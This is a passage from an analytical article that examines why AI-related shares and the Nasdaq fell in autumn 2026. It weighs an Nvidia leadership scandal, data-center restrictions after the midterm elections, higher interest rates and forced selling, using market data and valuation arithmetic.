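Large companies usually survive the loss of a chief executive without much trouble. Nvidia was more exposed than most because some of its business depended on Huang's word. Musk wrote that many of its supply deals were "a handshake with Jensen, not a written contract", and that Nvidia would lose at least some of them without him. Huang had once said of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, "We don't have a contract, and that's pretty great."

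A supplier that has only a personal understanding with the head of a company, rather than a written contract, can reconsider when that person leaves, and may offer its scarce factory capacity to a competitor that pays more. Investors couldn't check how many such understandings Nvidia had, or how many would outlast Huang. There was also no obvious deputy who knew. Sixty people reported directly to Huang, an arrangement that Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a leadership expert at Yale, called "absurd" because it left nobody else with a view of the whole company.

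Huang had also made Nvidia a source of money for its customers. If a successor had withdrawn that support, those customers would have had less to spend on chips from anyone. This helps explain why AMD, a competing chipmaker, lost more than 10% on 20 November. If investors had feared only that Nvidia would be badly run, AMD should have gained, because it stood to pick up Nvidia's orders. On Monday, when Nvidia got its leader back, AMD rose 6.9%, CoreWeave 22% and Micron about 19%. Investors seem to have thought that Nvidia's trouble threatened AI spending in general.

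A simple calculation shows how that fear could move share prices so much. Suppose investors think Nvidia is worth $4 trillion if Huang's arrangements survive and $2 trillion if they fall apart. If they think both outcomes are equally likely, they should pay $3 trillion. Once Huang returns and they stop worrying about the bad outcome, they should pay $4 trillion, even though customers want no more chips than before. The probabilities and the $2 trillion are invented, but Nvidia's actual market value rose from about $3 trillion on Friday to nearly $4 trillion on Monday.

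The rebound is the best evidence for this view. If investors had concluded in November that AI demand was collapsing, the return of Nvidia's former chief executive would have given them little reason to value the company a trillion dollars higher.

But it also counts against the view that the boom is sound. A business that can lose so much value over one resignation depends heavily on unwritten promises, and so do the companies that need its money. Confidence and demand are also hard to separate, because many AI companies pay for chips with money they raise from investors. If investors stay frightened for long enough, orders will fall.

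### Record results and a falling share price

Nvidia's sales were still rising. On 17 November, five days after Huang resigned, Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October, up 103% from a year earlier and 20% from the previous quarter. Data centers accounted for $107.6 billion of it. Operating income, the profit from its business before tax and investment gains, more than doubled to $77.5 billion.

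The company also expected growth to continue, forecasting revenue of about $130 billion for the following quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). It raised its forecast of revenue growth for its next financial year, which roughly matches calendar 2027, to about 75%. For the $130 billion forecast, it assumed no sales of data center computing products in China, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026).

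These results didn't stop the selling, and several things may explain why. The quarter had ended 18 days before Huang resigned, so strong October sales couldn't reassure investors who worried that the handshake deals would fall through or that customers couldn't pay for chips in 2027. The forecasts came from an interim chief executive. The reports about the SEC followed, and they were especially damaging because good results only help if investors trust the accounts.

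By 20 November investors were paying remarkably little for Nvidia's reported profits:

| | Share price | Profit per share in the latest reported quarter | Price ÷ four times that profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| October record | $239.24 | $2.46 | 24.3 |
| Close on 20 November | about $124.50 | $2.70 | 11.5 |
| Close on 23 November | about $164 | $2.70 | 15.2 |

The two November prices are estimates from Monday's opening price of $165.57 and the percentage gains that day.

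Under the simple formula, investors who want an 8% return should pay 11.5 times next year's profit only if they expect profits to shrink by about 0.7% a year forever. Nvidia had just forecast revenue growth of 75%. Someone who believes the boom is sound can reasonably attribute that gap to panic.

People who believe there was a bubble can explain the same price without assuming that investors panicked. If profits were about to halve and then grow by 3.7% a year, $124.50 would be a fair price. Profits could easily halve at the end of a construction boom, when customers have all the equipment they need. The low price therefore shows that investors had stopped believing Nvidia's forecast, but it doesn't show whether they were right to stop believing it.

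### What Huang's return left open

Nvidia's shares had been falling well before Huang resigned. They lost a third of their value between 9 and 20 November, which implies a price of around $187 on 9 November, already roughly a fifth below the October record. The first reports of the affair may explain some of that earlier fall, but Karan Ramchandani of Post Oak Group, an investment manager quoted by Veiga, thought Huang's departure might have been only the "catalyst" for concerns that had "been building for some time".

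Those concerns were about whether AI companies could keep borrowing and spending on this scale, and whether they would earn enough to justify it. St. Aubin objected on the day of the rebound that "Jensen's return doesn't answer the big questions investors were grappling with." Before long, his warning of more selling looked reasonable, at least for Nvidia.

Huang's return also brought new uncertainties. Parekh pointed out that Huang now partly owed his job to the president and faced a public that knew much more about how he had run the company. Elizabeth Warren, the Democratic senator who will lead the Senate Banking Committee in 2027, called the reinstatement "reckless" and promised to investigate whether Nvidia had complied with export controls. Several congressional committees were already investigating the affair and the suspected diversion of Nvidia's chips to China. California's attorney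 general's office said that what Nvidia had told investors about its ties to China still needed to be investigated.

Huang appeared before Congress twice in the first week of December. *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell more than 3% on 2 December after lawmakers said his explanations had not convinced them. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager at Argent Capital, told Xinhua that investors had given Huang "a pass, but lawmakers and regulators have not". The next day, senators of both parties attacked him over the affair.

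On 4 December Nvidia's shares fell another 7.8% on a report that the company would probably delay its quarterly filing, the detailed accounts it must submit to the SEC. Kress had said days earlier that the filing was in its final stages and on schedule, according to The News International's *Nvidia likely to delay its quarterly financial report* (2026). Nvidia confirmed the delay later that day, and the shares fell a further 3.5% in after-hours trading.

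The company gave its reasons in a notice described in MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed* (2026). It had found "material weaknesses", flaws in its financial controls serious enough that a significant error in the accounts could go unnoticed. Senior leaders had "failed to set an appropriate tone" and had not disclosed relationships as the company's code of conduct required. Investors could no longer rely on what management and the auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, had concluded about the controls in the last annual report. Nvidia was also checking whether certain shipments in Taiwan had complied with US rules.

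The late filing is embarrassing, but it doesn't mean the reported profits were wrong. Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson told MarketWatch that the notice indicated no misstatement, which "appears to remove the bigger risk". Nvidia expected to file within the extension period, which is typically five days. It last filed late in 2006, when it had to restate three years of accounts because of errors in stock-based pay.

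If Nvidia's accounts hold up this time, the fears about its bookkeeping will look exaggerated, as believers in a sound boom would expect. The other bad news that day is harder for them to dismiss. OpenAI was falling behind its own revenue targets for the fourth quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). Oracle's shares fell to their lowest price in more than three years. A scandal at Nvidia can frighten investors without reducing demand for AI, but missed revenue targets at OpenAI would suggest that customers are buying less than the industry had planned for.

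## The view that politics and interest rates drove the fall

Other people attribute the fall to politics and interest rates rather than to the AI companies. Democrats who had promised to restrict data centers won the midterm elections on 3 November, and persistent inflation led investors to expect higher interest rates.

President Trump gave the most extreme version of the political explanation. He wrote on social media on Sunday 22 November that the market had lost more than $6 trillion since the election, and that this was "100% due" to the Democrats (Trump, 2026). Analysts who blamed the election in part had a narrower concern, that new governors might stop companies from building data centers and so reduce demand for chips.

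### What the winners had promised

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress, but the governorships mattered more for data centers. Congress would have to pass a law to restrict construction, and Trump could veto it. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Democrat wins will slow data center construction*, governors can influence permits, regulation and tax breaks without federal action, although they need their state legislatures for some of this.

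Three of the new governors had campaigned on restricting data centers. Gina Hinojosa in Texas promised to temporarily ban building them and to end subsidies and tax breaks for the big developers. Amy Acton in Ohio wanted a temporary ban unless developers paid all their utility costs, used union labor and met environmental standards. Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia promised a pause while the state studied the effects on electricity bills, communities and the environment.

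Democrats flipped governorships in states with 37% of the country's planned data center capacity, according to *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (Jassem, 2026). Texas already has more capacity running and under construction than any other state.

Almost all the winners supported some kind of restriction on data centers. Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) counted 34 newly elected governors, of whom 12 supported a ban or moratorium and another 20 wanted regulation or conditions. One of the 12, Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire, was a Republican. In Congress, only 61 of the 393 winners it analyzed supported a ban or moratorium at any level of government, far too few to pass one. Voters had also approved 38 local ballot measures against data centers by the afternoon after the election, according to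 CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* (2026).

Investors had good reason to take the governors' powers seriously, because Greg Abbott, the Republican running for reelection against Hinojosa in Texas, had just used them. In August he stopped approving new grid connections for data centers while regulators audited the proposed projects. He later told regulators to pause new permits until they finished auditing the projects' electricity and water use. Hinojosa called this "nothing more than an election year stunt".

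But Abbott's pauses also weaken the case that the election changed everything. The election should affect a chipmaker's share price only through the difference between what Hinojosa will do and what Abbott would have done. Abbott was already blocking new projects, so restrictions were likely to continue in some form whoever won.

The new governors may also find it hard to keep their promises. Texas, Ohio and Georgia aren't among the states where Democrats gained full control of the government, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), so Hinojosa, Acton and Bottoms will probably have to bargain with Republican legislators over any new law. In Wisconsin, where Democrats gained full control, Governor-elect David Crowley supported a moratorium during the campaign, but two days after winning was discussing milder ideas, such as making developers disclose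 their water and energy use and requiring community support for each project.

If every state in Jassem's 37% delayed all its planned data centers by one year and nothing else changed, the planned orders as a whole would lose roughly 2.7% of their value. To an investor who wants an 8% yearly return, a dollar that arrives a year late is worth about 7.4% less, and 37% of 7.4% is about 2.7%. Nvidia's shares fell by about 9% on 5 November alone, even though Nvidia also sells chips to customers outside the United States, whose orders these delays would not affect.

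Investors therefore either feared something worse than a one-year delay or overreacted. In *Nasdaq enters correction as AI stocks sink after midterm elections* (Almazora, 2026), Melissa Brown of the investment software company SimCorp thought the new officials were unlikely to stop the buildout altogether, but argued that any slowdown would worry investors because "the AI growth story has largely depended on" building quickly. If investors read the election as a sign that voters would hold back data centers for many years, they could reasonably lower their long-run growth forecasts, and a small change in those forecasts has a large effect on prices.

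### The two days after the election

On Thursday 5 November, the Nasdaq fell 5.5% to 24,315, 11.9% below its October record. All 11 sectors of the S&P 500 fell, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI selloff sparks market rout* (2026). Trump blamed the Democrats that day, calling it "one of the Worst Days in History based on the results of the Election". Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Trump blames Democrats for stock market plunge after sweeping midterm victories* that Trump also warned Americans about their 401(k)s, the retirement accounts in which many hold shares.

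Jay Hatfield, chief executive of the investment firm Infrastructure Capital Advisors, called the selling "a true panic" and "100 percent about the chip stocks and the potential slowdown in the AI trade". His explanation fits the fear of construction pauses, but he blamed the prospect of less AI spending and didn't mention the Democrats' wider policies. The research firm MRB Partners gave the election a smaller role. It thought investors were already abandoning the most speculative AI shares and the results would "add to headwinds", according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI wipeout erases post-election rally* (2026).

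Shares rose the day before the fall, which is hard to explain if Democrats in general frightened investors. By the time markets opened on Wednesday 4 November, investors knew that the Democrats had won Congress and the key governorships. The Nasdaq rose 1.4% that day and the S&P 500 rose 1.6%. The Dow gained 3%, its best day after a midterm election since 1982, according to Kiplinger's *Dow Rallies 1,569 Points on Midterm Relief*.

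It's easier to explain if investors feared restrictions on data centers in particular, because the shares most exposed to them fell on Wednesday too:

| | Wednesday 4 November | Thursday 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq | +1.4% | −5.5% |
| CoreWeave (rents out computing power) | −9.9% | −13% to −17% |
| Nvidia | −3.2% | about −9% |
| Caterpillar (construction and power equipment) | −5.2% | about −5% |
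| Amazon | +6.1% | about −1.7% |
| Alphabet (owner of Google) | +3.2% | about −1% |

The Wednesday figures are from Kiplinger. Thursday's figures for individual companies are from Almazora and show their losses during afternoon trading.

A construction pause would hurt Amazon and Alphabet less than Nvidia, which may explain why they did so much better. They would spend less on chips, and data center capacity would become scarcer, perhaps making the enormous data centers they already own more profitable. Nvidia and Caterpillar would lose sales.

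This is decent evidence that investors were worried about AI construction, though the same shares would also have fallen if investors had lost faith in AI spending for another reason. The timing points to the election. Keith Parker, a strategist at the bank UBS, wrote on Wednesday that the Democrats' victory would probably affect shares most through state regulation of data centers.

The election gave investors reasons to buy other shares. It had removed uncertainty about who would control Congress, and the price of US crude oil fell 7.7% on Wednesday as traders expected changes in foreign policy. Jakub Rochlitz, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, thought the result might make Trump less willing to escalate the war with Iran. Cheaper oil would lower inflation, which would reduce the pressure to raise interest rates. The election result could therefore help most companies while hurting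 those that supply data centers.

The delay is harder to dismiss, because most of the selling came on Thursday, when investors had known the main results for more than a day. Some may have needed time to work out which governors had promised what. Tim Holland, chief investment officer at the wealth management company Orion, thought investors were stepping back until they understood what the results meant for AI spending. But the smartphone chipmaker Qualcomm had also just reported disappointing sales, which gave investors a reason to sell chip shares regardless of the results in Texas or Ohio.

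### Checking Trump's figures

The Nasdaq fell about 11% between election day and 20 November, not the 20% Trump claimed on 22 November. That estimate uses an election-day close of about 25,380, worked back from Wednesday's gain. Even from its October record, the index had fallen 18.1%.

The claim about $6 trillion is better supported. The S&P 500 fell by about 8.7% between election day and 20 November. Baker estimates the whole US stock market at around $80 trillion, and 8.7% of that is about $7 trillion.

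The weakest part of Trump's claim is the "100%". The Nasdaq closed about 8% below its record on election day, so about 45% of the points it lost between 6 October and 20 November were lost before anyone knew the results. The Nasdaq-100 had entered a correction on the Monday before the vote. Some investors may have sold early because they expected Democratic victories, but then the results shouldn't have been such a shock on Thursday.

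Trump also stood to benefit from the explanation. His party had just lost Congress, and voters whose savings were shrinking might otherwise have blamed the White House.

### Why investors expected higher interest rates

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, aims for inflation of 2% a year. To lower inflation, it raises the interest rate at which banks lend to each other overnight, which makes other borrowing more expensive and discourages spending. In September 2026 it raised this rate for the first time in three years. In October it kept the rate between 3.75% and 4%, and its chairman, Kevin Warsh, said inflation had been above target for close to six years, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026).

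Prices were 3.8% higher in August than a year earlier, according to staff estimates in the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026). The staff thought inflation had increased over the year mostly because companies were passing on the cost of tariffs, conflict abroad had made energy and other supplies more expensive, and the AI buildout had pushed up the prices of consumer technology products.

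Oil was the most unpredictable of these. The war with Iran had disrupted shipments from the Middle East, and higher oil prices raise the cost of fuel, transport and many manufactured goods. In early December, traders were still worried about attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage through which tankers leave the Persian Gulf. Brent crude, the international benchmark, cost about $95 a barrel on 2 December, according to Xinhua.

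October's inflation figures, published on 10 November, were worse than economists had expected. Consumer prices rose 0.4% in the month. Excluding food and energy, they rose 0.3% for the third month in a row (Kaufman, 2026, *Hot Inflation Sends the 10 Year Back Above 5%*). This suggested that inflation was spreading beyond oil. Most Federal Reserve policymakers already worried that inflation could persist even if the effects of fuel prices, tariffs and AI construction faded.

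By 18 November investors put the chance of an interest rate increase at the Federal Reserve's December meeting at nearly 95%, according to ABC News' *Fed minutes* (2026). They expected a rise of a quarter of a percentage point, announced on 9 December. An increase that nearly everyone expects should have little effect on shares when it happens, because investors have already allowed for it, so surprises matter more. On 18 November, in the middle of the Nasdaq's worst week, the Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller called for a half-point increase and said several more might have to follow.

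Shares depend more on long-term rates than on the overnight rate. The usual benchmark is the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds, the yearly return investors get from lending to the US government for ten years. It reflects the rates they expect the Federal Reserve to set over that period, plus extra for the risk of tying up their money. The yield rose above 5% on 14 September for the first time since 2023, according to IANS's *US Treasury yield breaches 5 per cent as inflation fears mount* (2026). It was 4.89% on 4 November and 5.10% by mid-November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Hits 5.10%* (2026). On 4 December it was 5.02%.

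### How higher rates lower share prices

Investors who can earn 5% on US Treasury bonds will want more than that from shares, which are riskier. If they want an extra 3 percentage points, they require a return of 8%. If the Treasury yield then rises by half a point and they still want the extra 3 points, they require 8.5%. They can only get that higher return from the same future profits by paying less for the shares.

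This is called discounting. Under the formula given earlier, a fair price is next year's payout ÷ (required return − growth). If a company will pay $1 per share next year and its payouts grow by 4% a year, raising the required return from 8% to 8.5% cuts the fair price from $25 to $22.22, or by about 11%.

Faster-growing companies lose more:

| Yearly growth in payouts | Price if investors require 8% | Price if they require 8.5% | Change |
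|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $12.50 | $11.76 | −5.9% |
| 2% | $16.67 | $15.38 | −7.7% |
| 4% | $25.00 | $22.22 | −11.1% |
| 6% | $50.00 | $40.00 | −20.0% |

A higher required return reduces the value of distant payments most, because investors discount a payment once for every year they have to wait for it. Raising the required return from 8% to 8.5% cuts the present value of $100 due next year by less than 0.5%, but cuts that of $100 due in 30 years by about 13%. At a required return of 8%, a company with no growth gets 46% of its value from payouts more than ten years away, while one growing at 6% a year gets 83%.

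Many AI companies should be especially sensitive to interest rates. A laboratory that loses money today is worth something only because investors expect large profits later, and higher rates reduce the present value of those profits. Companies that borrow to build data centers also pay more interest when rates rise.

Higher rates could also explain why price-to-earnings ratios fell during 2026, which is harder to explain on the bubble view. In September, the official who manages the Federal Reserve's market operations noted that fall and attributed the year's rise in share prices entirely to actual and expected profits. Both are roughly what one would expect if profits were growing quickly and rising yields were making investors less willing to pay for them.

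The November fall was larger than the rise in yields would explain in either example. The ten-year yield rose by about 0.21 percentage points between 4 November and the middle of the month, which would lower the share price by about 5% in the example with 4% growth and by 9.5% in the one with 6% growth. The Nasdaq fell 12.1% between 4 and 20 November. Explaining the whole drop since October would take a rise of about 0.9 points, as in the earlier example of nervous investors. Yet the yield had already touched 5% in September, three weeks before the Nasdaq set its October record.

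Higher rates probably made AI shares more fragile and may account for some of the loss, but they can't account for most of it. They also weren't entirely independent of the AI boom, which raised some consumer prices and led companies to borrow so heavily that they competed with the government for lenders' money. Market participants thought this competition had helped push Treasury yields up.

### Testing the two explanations

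If politics drove the fall, AI shares should have dropped most on days when investors learned what governments would allow, most clearly 4 and 5 November. They should fall again on news such as a governor-elect announcing a firm date for a moratorium, and rally if a governor backs down. The biggest losers should be chipmakers, companies that rent out new data centers and suppliers of power equipment, especially those with many projects in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Shares of food companies and drugmakers should barely move.

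If interest rates drove the fall, the worst days should be those when investors came to expect higher rates, such as 10 November, when the inflation figures came out, or 18 November, when Waller spoke. Losses should also extend well beyond AI, including to homebuilders, which depend on mortgages, and utilities, which carry a lot of debt. Among technology companies, shares of those with no profits yet should fall further than shares of Nvidia, which was already earning tens of billions of dollars a quarter.

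Trading on Tuesday 17 November partly fit this view. Every sector of the S&P 500 fell, with financial companies and utilities losing the most, while Nvidia fell only 0.4%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall for 4th straight day as AI sell-off deepens* (2026). But the Nasdaq lost just 0.7% that day, and the worst losses among technology companies were at software firms such as Salesforce, which fell 9.5%.

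Comparing shares and yields on the same day can mislead, because frightened investors often sell shares and buy government bonds, which pushes yields down. This happened on 5 November. A fall in yields during a sell-off doesn't prove that earlier rises in yields didn't hurt shares. A fairer test is to check how AI shares did in the few sessions after inflation news pushed yields up.

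## How well each explanation fits the daily record

The timing of the Nasdaq's fall does not rule out the Nvidia scandal as the main cause. The index lost 4,982 points between its October record and 20 November. It had lost 3,285 points by the close of 5 November, a week before Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia, but it regained about 1,050 before he left. It then fell about 2,750 points by 20 November, more than half of the total loss.

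### Why the starting date matters

| Period | Change in points | Share of the total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Record on 6 October to election day, 3 November | −2,220 | 45% |
| 4 and 5 November | −1,065 | 21% |
| 6 to 12 November | +1,050 | −21% |
| 13 to 20 November | −2,747 | 55% |

The closes of 3 and 12 November are estimates, worked back from the next day's close and percentage change.

By the close of 12 November, the Nasdaq was almost exactly where it had been on election day. Only 45% of the total loss had occurred by then, and the rest came in the next six sessions. Nvidia's shares fell in all six, according to Xinhua.

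Two thirds of the fall came before Huang resigned if it is measured only to the low of 5 November, but more than half came after if the rebound is counted. The loss of 1,065 points in two days is evidence for blaming the election, though the net loss a week later was close to zero, which is evidence against it.

The rebound suggests that investors either changed their minds about the new governors or had sold more than they needed to. The election may still have done harm, because without it the index might have climbed well above its election-day level by 12 November.

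The Nasdaq lost its first 2,220 points before the election results or Huang's resignation, so doubts about AI prices or interest rates must explain much of that loss.

### Nvidia's direct effect on the index

A company's effect on an index is its weight multiplied by the percentage change in its share price. A company with a weight of 10% whose shares fall by 20% takes 2 percentage points off the index.

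Nvidia's weight differs between Nasdaq indexes. The Composite weights companies purely by market value, while the Nasdaq-100 reduces the weights of its largest members (FitzGerald 2026, *Fidelity's Broader Nasdaq ETF Has a Surprise for QQQ Investors*). Nvidia made up about 7.6% of the main Nasdaq-100 fund at the end of June (Mauck 2026, *Nvidia Is the Biggest Bet in Your Index Fund*). In July it made up 11.5% of a Fidelity fund that tracks the Composite, according to Pensions & Investments, and another profile of that fund, *Fidelity Nasdaq Composite Index ETF*, lists it at 11.6%.

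By 19 November Nvidia's weight in the Composite was lower, because its shares had fallen about 39% from their October record and the index only 13.5%. If the weight was 11.6% at the record, it had dropped to about 8.1%. A second estimate is slightly higher, at about 9%. Companies on the Nasdaq lost over $4 trillion in a week when the index fell 10%, so they were worth roughly $38 trillion on 19 November, of which Nvidia made up about $3.5 trillion.

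| | 20 November | 23 November |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's weight at the previous close | 8% to 9% | 7.4% to 8.4% |
| Nvidia's move | −14.0% | +31.5% |
| Nvidia's direct effect, in percentage points | −1.1 to −1.3 | +2.3 to +2.6 |
| The Nasdaq's move | −5.28% | +6.51% |
| Nvidia's share of the Nasdaq's move | 21% to 24% | 36% to 41% |
| Average move of all other companies | about −4.5% | +4.2% to +4.5% |

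Nvidia therefore directly caused less than a quarter of Friday's fall and about two fifths of Monday's rise, even though on Monday it made the largest one-day gain in market value on record.

Nvidia accounted for a larger share of the Nasdaq's decline over the whole period from 6 October to 20 November. Its shares lost about 48%, which took at least 5.6 percentage points off the index, nearly a third of the 18.1% drop. If they had stayed at their 6 October price and nothing else had changed, the Nasdaq would have closed at about 24,150 on 20 November, still up about 4% for the year.

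In the final week, however, Nvidia fell 22.7%, according to CNN's report on KSL, and that lowered the index by some 490 to 560 points. The Nasdaq finished 624 points below its 2025 close, so it would have narrowly lost its gain for the year even if Nvidia had ended the week unchanged.

These are direct effects only. AMD, Micron and CoreWeave also fell on news about Nvidia, and weights can't separate those losses from the ones they would have had anyway.

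### What Huang's return failed to restore

If Huang's departure had caused the whole fall in the six sessions after 12 November, his return should have reversed most of it. The Nasdaq regained 1,472 points on 23 November, just over half of the 2,747 it had lost in those sessions and about 30% of its total loss since the record high.

Nvidia's shares closed at about $164 that Monday, slightly above their price of around $161 on Friday 13 November, so they had recovered all of the following week's loss. The Nasdaq was still 1,047 points, or 4.2%, below its close on the 13th, and other companies accounted for all of that gap.

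This doesn't entirely rule out Nvidia as a cause. Huang's return did not end the reported inquiry into the company's accounts, and investors may have kept selling shares in its customers and suppliers because of the inquiry. Nvidia's own shares were also still about 12% below their price of 9 November.

The days that followed make Nvidia look less central. It closed at $156.67 on 1 December (Mauck, 2026, *Nvidia Slides After Jensen Huang's Capitol Hill Testimony*), about 4% lower than on the day Huang returned, and it fell again the next day. The Nasdaq still gained 2.8% between 23 November and 3 December, so investors were evidently willing to buy other shares while Nvidia fell.

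### Which shares fell

Worries about AI should hit technology shares hardest, while a scare about interest rates should hurt most companies.

| Day | Nasdaq | Dow | How widely shares moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 October | −1.9% | −0.1% | S&P 500 fell 1.1% |
| 22 October | −2.6% | up less than 0.1% | Most US shares rose |
| 5 November | −5.5% | −3.4% | All 11 sectors of the S&P 500 fell |
| 19 November | −2.3% | −2.2% | More than 90% of S&P 500 shares fell |
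| 20 November | −5.3% | −1.9% | 10 of 11 sectors fell |
| 23 November | +6.5% | +3.0% | 9 of 11 sectors rose |

The clearest AI sell-off was on 22 October, before the election and Huang's resignation. ABC News reported that technology's losses were so large that they hid gains in most other US shares.

On 20 November, technology shares in the S&P 500 fell 7.1%, while shares of consumer staples companies, which make and sell everyday goods such as food and soap, rose 0.7%. The next-worst sector, consumer discretionary, fell 3.5%. Investors were mostly selling technology shares rather than leaving the stock market.

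The fall of 5 November looks much broader, which doesn't fit well with the theory that investors feared limits on data centers, since planning limits in Texas wouldn't directly affect companies such as soap makers. But shares had jumped the day before, and dpa-AFX's *U.S. Stocks Pulling Back Sharply Following Yesterday's Rally* (2026) noted that Thursday's losses more than wiped out that rally. Over the two days, the Dow lost only about 0.5% while the Nasdaq lost 4.2%, so the selling since election day was concentrated in technology.

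The exception is 19 November, when the Dow fell almost as much as the Nasdaq and the Russell 2000 index of smaller companies lost 2.2%. Reporters blamed worries about AI, but such broad losses suggest that something else was also bothering investors.

An equal-weighted index gives another measure of breadth because it counts every company the same, regardless of size. By 13 November, a fund holding the Nasdaq-100 companies in equal amounts was up 13.2% for the year, compared with 10.9% for the ordinary Nasdaq-100 fund, according to *QQQ Is Almost Half In 10 Stocks* (Dong, 2026). The typical company was therefore doing better than the largest ones. That fits a sell-off centered on the largest AI companies, but the equal-weighted fund may already have been ahead in October. Checking this would require the fund's gain for the year as of the index's record high.

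### Interest rates

A rate shock should push Treasury yields up and share prices down, but on Friday 20 November both fell. According to Xinhua, the ten-year yield closed at 5.05% on Thursday and dropped as low as 4.91% on Friday. In the earlier example of a company whose payouts grow by 4% a year, a 0.14-percentage-point fall in the required return would raise the fair price by 3.6%.

Frightened investors buying bonds probably caused much of Friday's fall in yields, but that explanation is less convincing for the autumn as a whole:

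| Date | Ten-year Treasury yield | Nasdaq's distance from its record |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | 5.28% (low of the day) | 0% |
| 20 October | just under 5.12% | −4.3% |
| 4 November | 4.89% | −6.8% |
| 19 November | 5.05% | −13.5% |
| 20 November | 4.91% (low of the day) | −18.1% |

Yields were lower when the market bottomed than when it peaked, and fear can't explain all of that decline. On 20 October, yields eased because weak housing data made further rate increases seem less urgent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed on upbeat earnings* (2026). Real estate and utility shares rose that day, as expected when rates fall, but technology shares barely moved.

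Between the lows of 6 October and 20 November, the yield fell by 0.37 percentage points. That alone would have raised the fair price in the example by about 10%. For the price to fall 18% instead, with the same expected profits, investors would have to become more wary of risk and want about 1.25 points more in extra return for owning shares.

Rates may still have contributed in other ways. Higher borrowing costs for companies such as Oracle and CoreWeave can take months to worry shareholders. Some daily falls also fit this explanation. On 14 October the Nasdaq fell 1.9% after a report showed that inflation had accelerated, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 10/14/2026* (2026). The broad fall of 19 November came a day after the Federal Reserve's Christopher Waller called for a half-point rate increase.

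If rates caused all the losses on those two days, they account for about 1,050 points, or a fifth of the total. This estimate attributes too much of the two days' losses to rates, since other worries were present on both days, but it also leaves out any slower effect. The inflation report of 10 November did less visible damage, and two sessions later the Nasdaq was still about 4% above its 5 November close.

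### Forced selling

Some investors sell because they have to, whatever they think of AI. An investor who buys $200 of shares with $100 of their own money and $100 of borrowed money has $40 left after a 30% fall. The broker may then demand more cash (a margin call) and sell the shares if the investor can't pay.

Leveraged funds have to sell when prices fall, even without a margin call. A fund that promises double the market's daily return holds $200 of shares for every $100 of its investors' money. If the shares fall 5%, they are worth $190 and the investors' stake is worth $90. To double the next day's return, the fund should hold only $180 of shares, so it sells $10. When prices rise, it has to buy.

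There is good evidence of this on 5 November. Morgan Stanley's derivatives team estimated that leveraged funds had to sell $57 billion of US shares that day, the most in records going back to 2007, as reported in 金融界's *大摩复盘美股暴跌* (2026). Hedge funds, which often invest with borrowed money, made their fifth-largest one-day cut in net leverage since 2010. Individual investors' sales in the first 90 minutes were the second-largest since 2016.

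The way the losses grew during the day also suggests that selling caused more selling. In early trading, shares were "mixed", according to Associated Press' *AI stocks keep falling, as oil prices and bond yields steady* (2026). Later that morning, Mauck reported the main S&P 500 fund down 1.8%. By early afternoon, Scripps News' *A wipeout for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) described a rout. The S&P 500 finished down 4.4%, although the election results hadn't changed since the morning. But ordinary panic could produce the same pattern, and some of the selling by hedge funds and individuals was surely voluntary.

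The $57 billion was also small next to the day's losses. US shares were worth around $80 trillion, so a 4.4% fall reduced their value by about $3.5 trillion. Even if every dollar of forced selling had lowered the market's value by ten dollars, leveraged funds would account for only a sixth of the loss. They probably mattered more for chipmakers, since many of these funds invest heavily in them.

Forced selling can't start a fall, because it begins only once prices have dropped. It can make a fall deeper than the news justifies, in which case prices should recover when the selling stops. The rebound between 6 and 12 November fits this pattern well. Leveraged funds would also have had to buy on 23 November, so that day's 6.5% rise is a somewhat inflated measure of how much investors valued Huang.

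The evidence of forced selling on 20 November is much weaker. *Erzwungene Liquidationen und Margin Calls* (2026), a German market report, relayed an analysis from the investing website Seeking Alpha that reported signs of forced liquidation, with hedge funds and institutions selling whatever they could. Investors desperate for cash usually also sell bonds and safe shares, since those are easy to sell, but Treasury bonds rallied and consumer staples rose that Friday. Hedge funds had also cut their positions since June by more than in any comparable period in at least ten years, so they may have had less left to sell.

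### Why daily tests can mislead

Reporters have to explain market moves within hours, and they usually pick the most prominent news of the day. On 22 October ABC News linked the swings in AI shares to worries about high interest rates, and the same report said Treasury yields had fallen sharply. Both statements can be true, since yields were still high, but if AI shares had risen by as much, reporters could have credited the fall in yields.

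Several things happened on each of the big days. On 20 November, the reports about Nvidia's accounts coincided with a 12.8% fall in shares of the software company Intuit, which had cut its outlook. A University of Michigan survey also found that consumers expected inflation of 3.7% over the next year, down from 4.7%, which was a reason for yields to fall other than fear. On 23 November, US crude oil fell 3.9% to its lowest price since August, according to Xinhua, so cheaper energy may have helped shares on the day Huang came back.

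The tests are better at distinguishing AI from interest rates as the cause of the fall than at distinguishing between the two main views of AI, a bubble and a temporary panic. Under both views, AI shares should fall furthest on bad news, so daily prices, which show what investors sold, are compatible with either.

Exact timing helps identify the cause of a move more than its size does. Nvidia's shares jumped as soon as trading opened after Huang's reinstatement, so another explanation is unlikely. The 2,220 points that the Nasdaq lost before the vote can't be tied to a comparable moment.

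## Whether AI revenue can pay for AI spending

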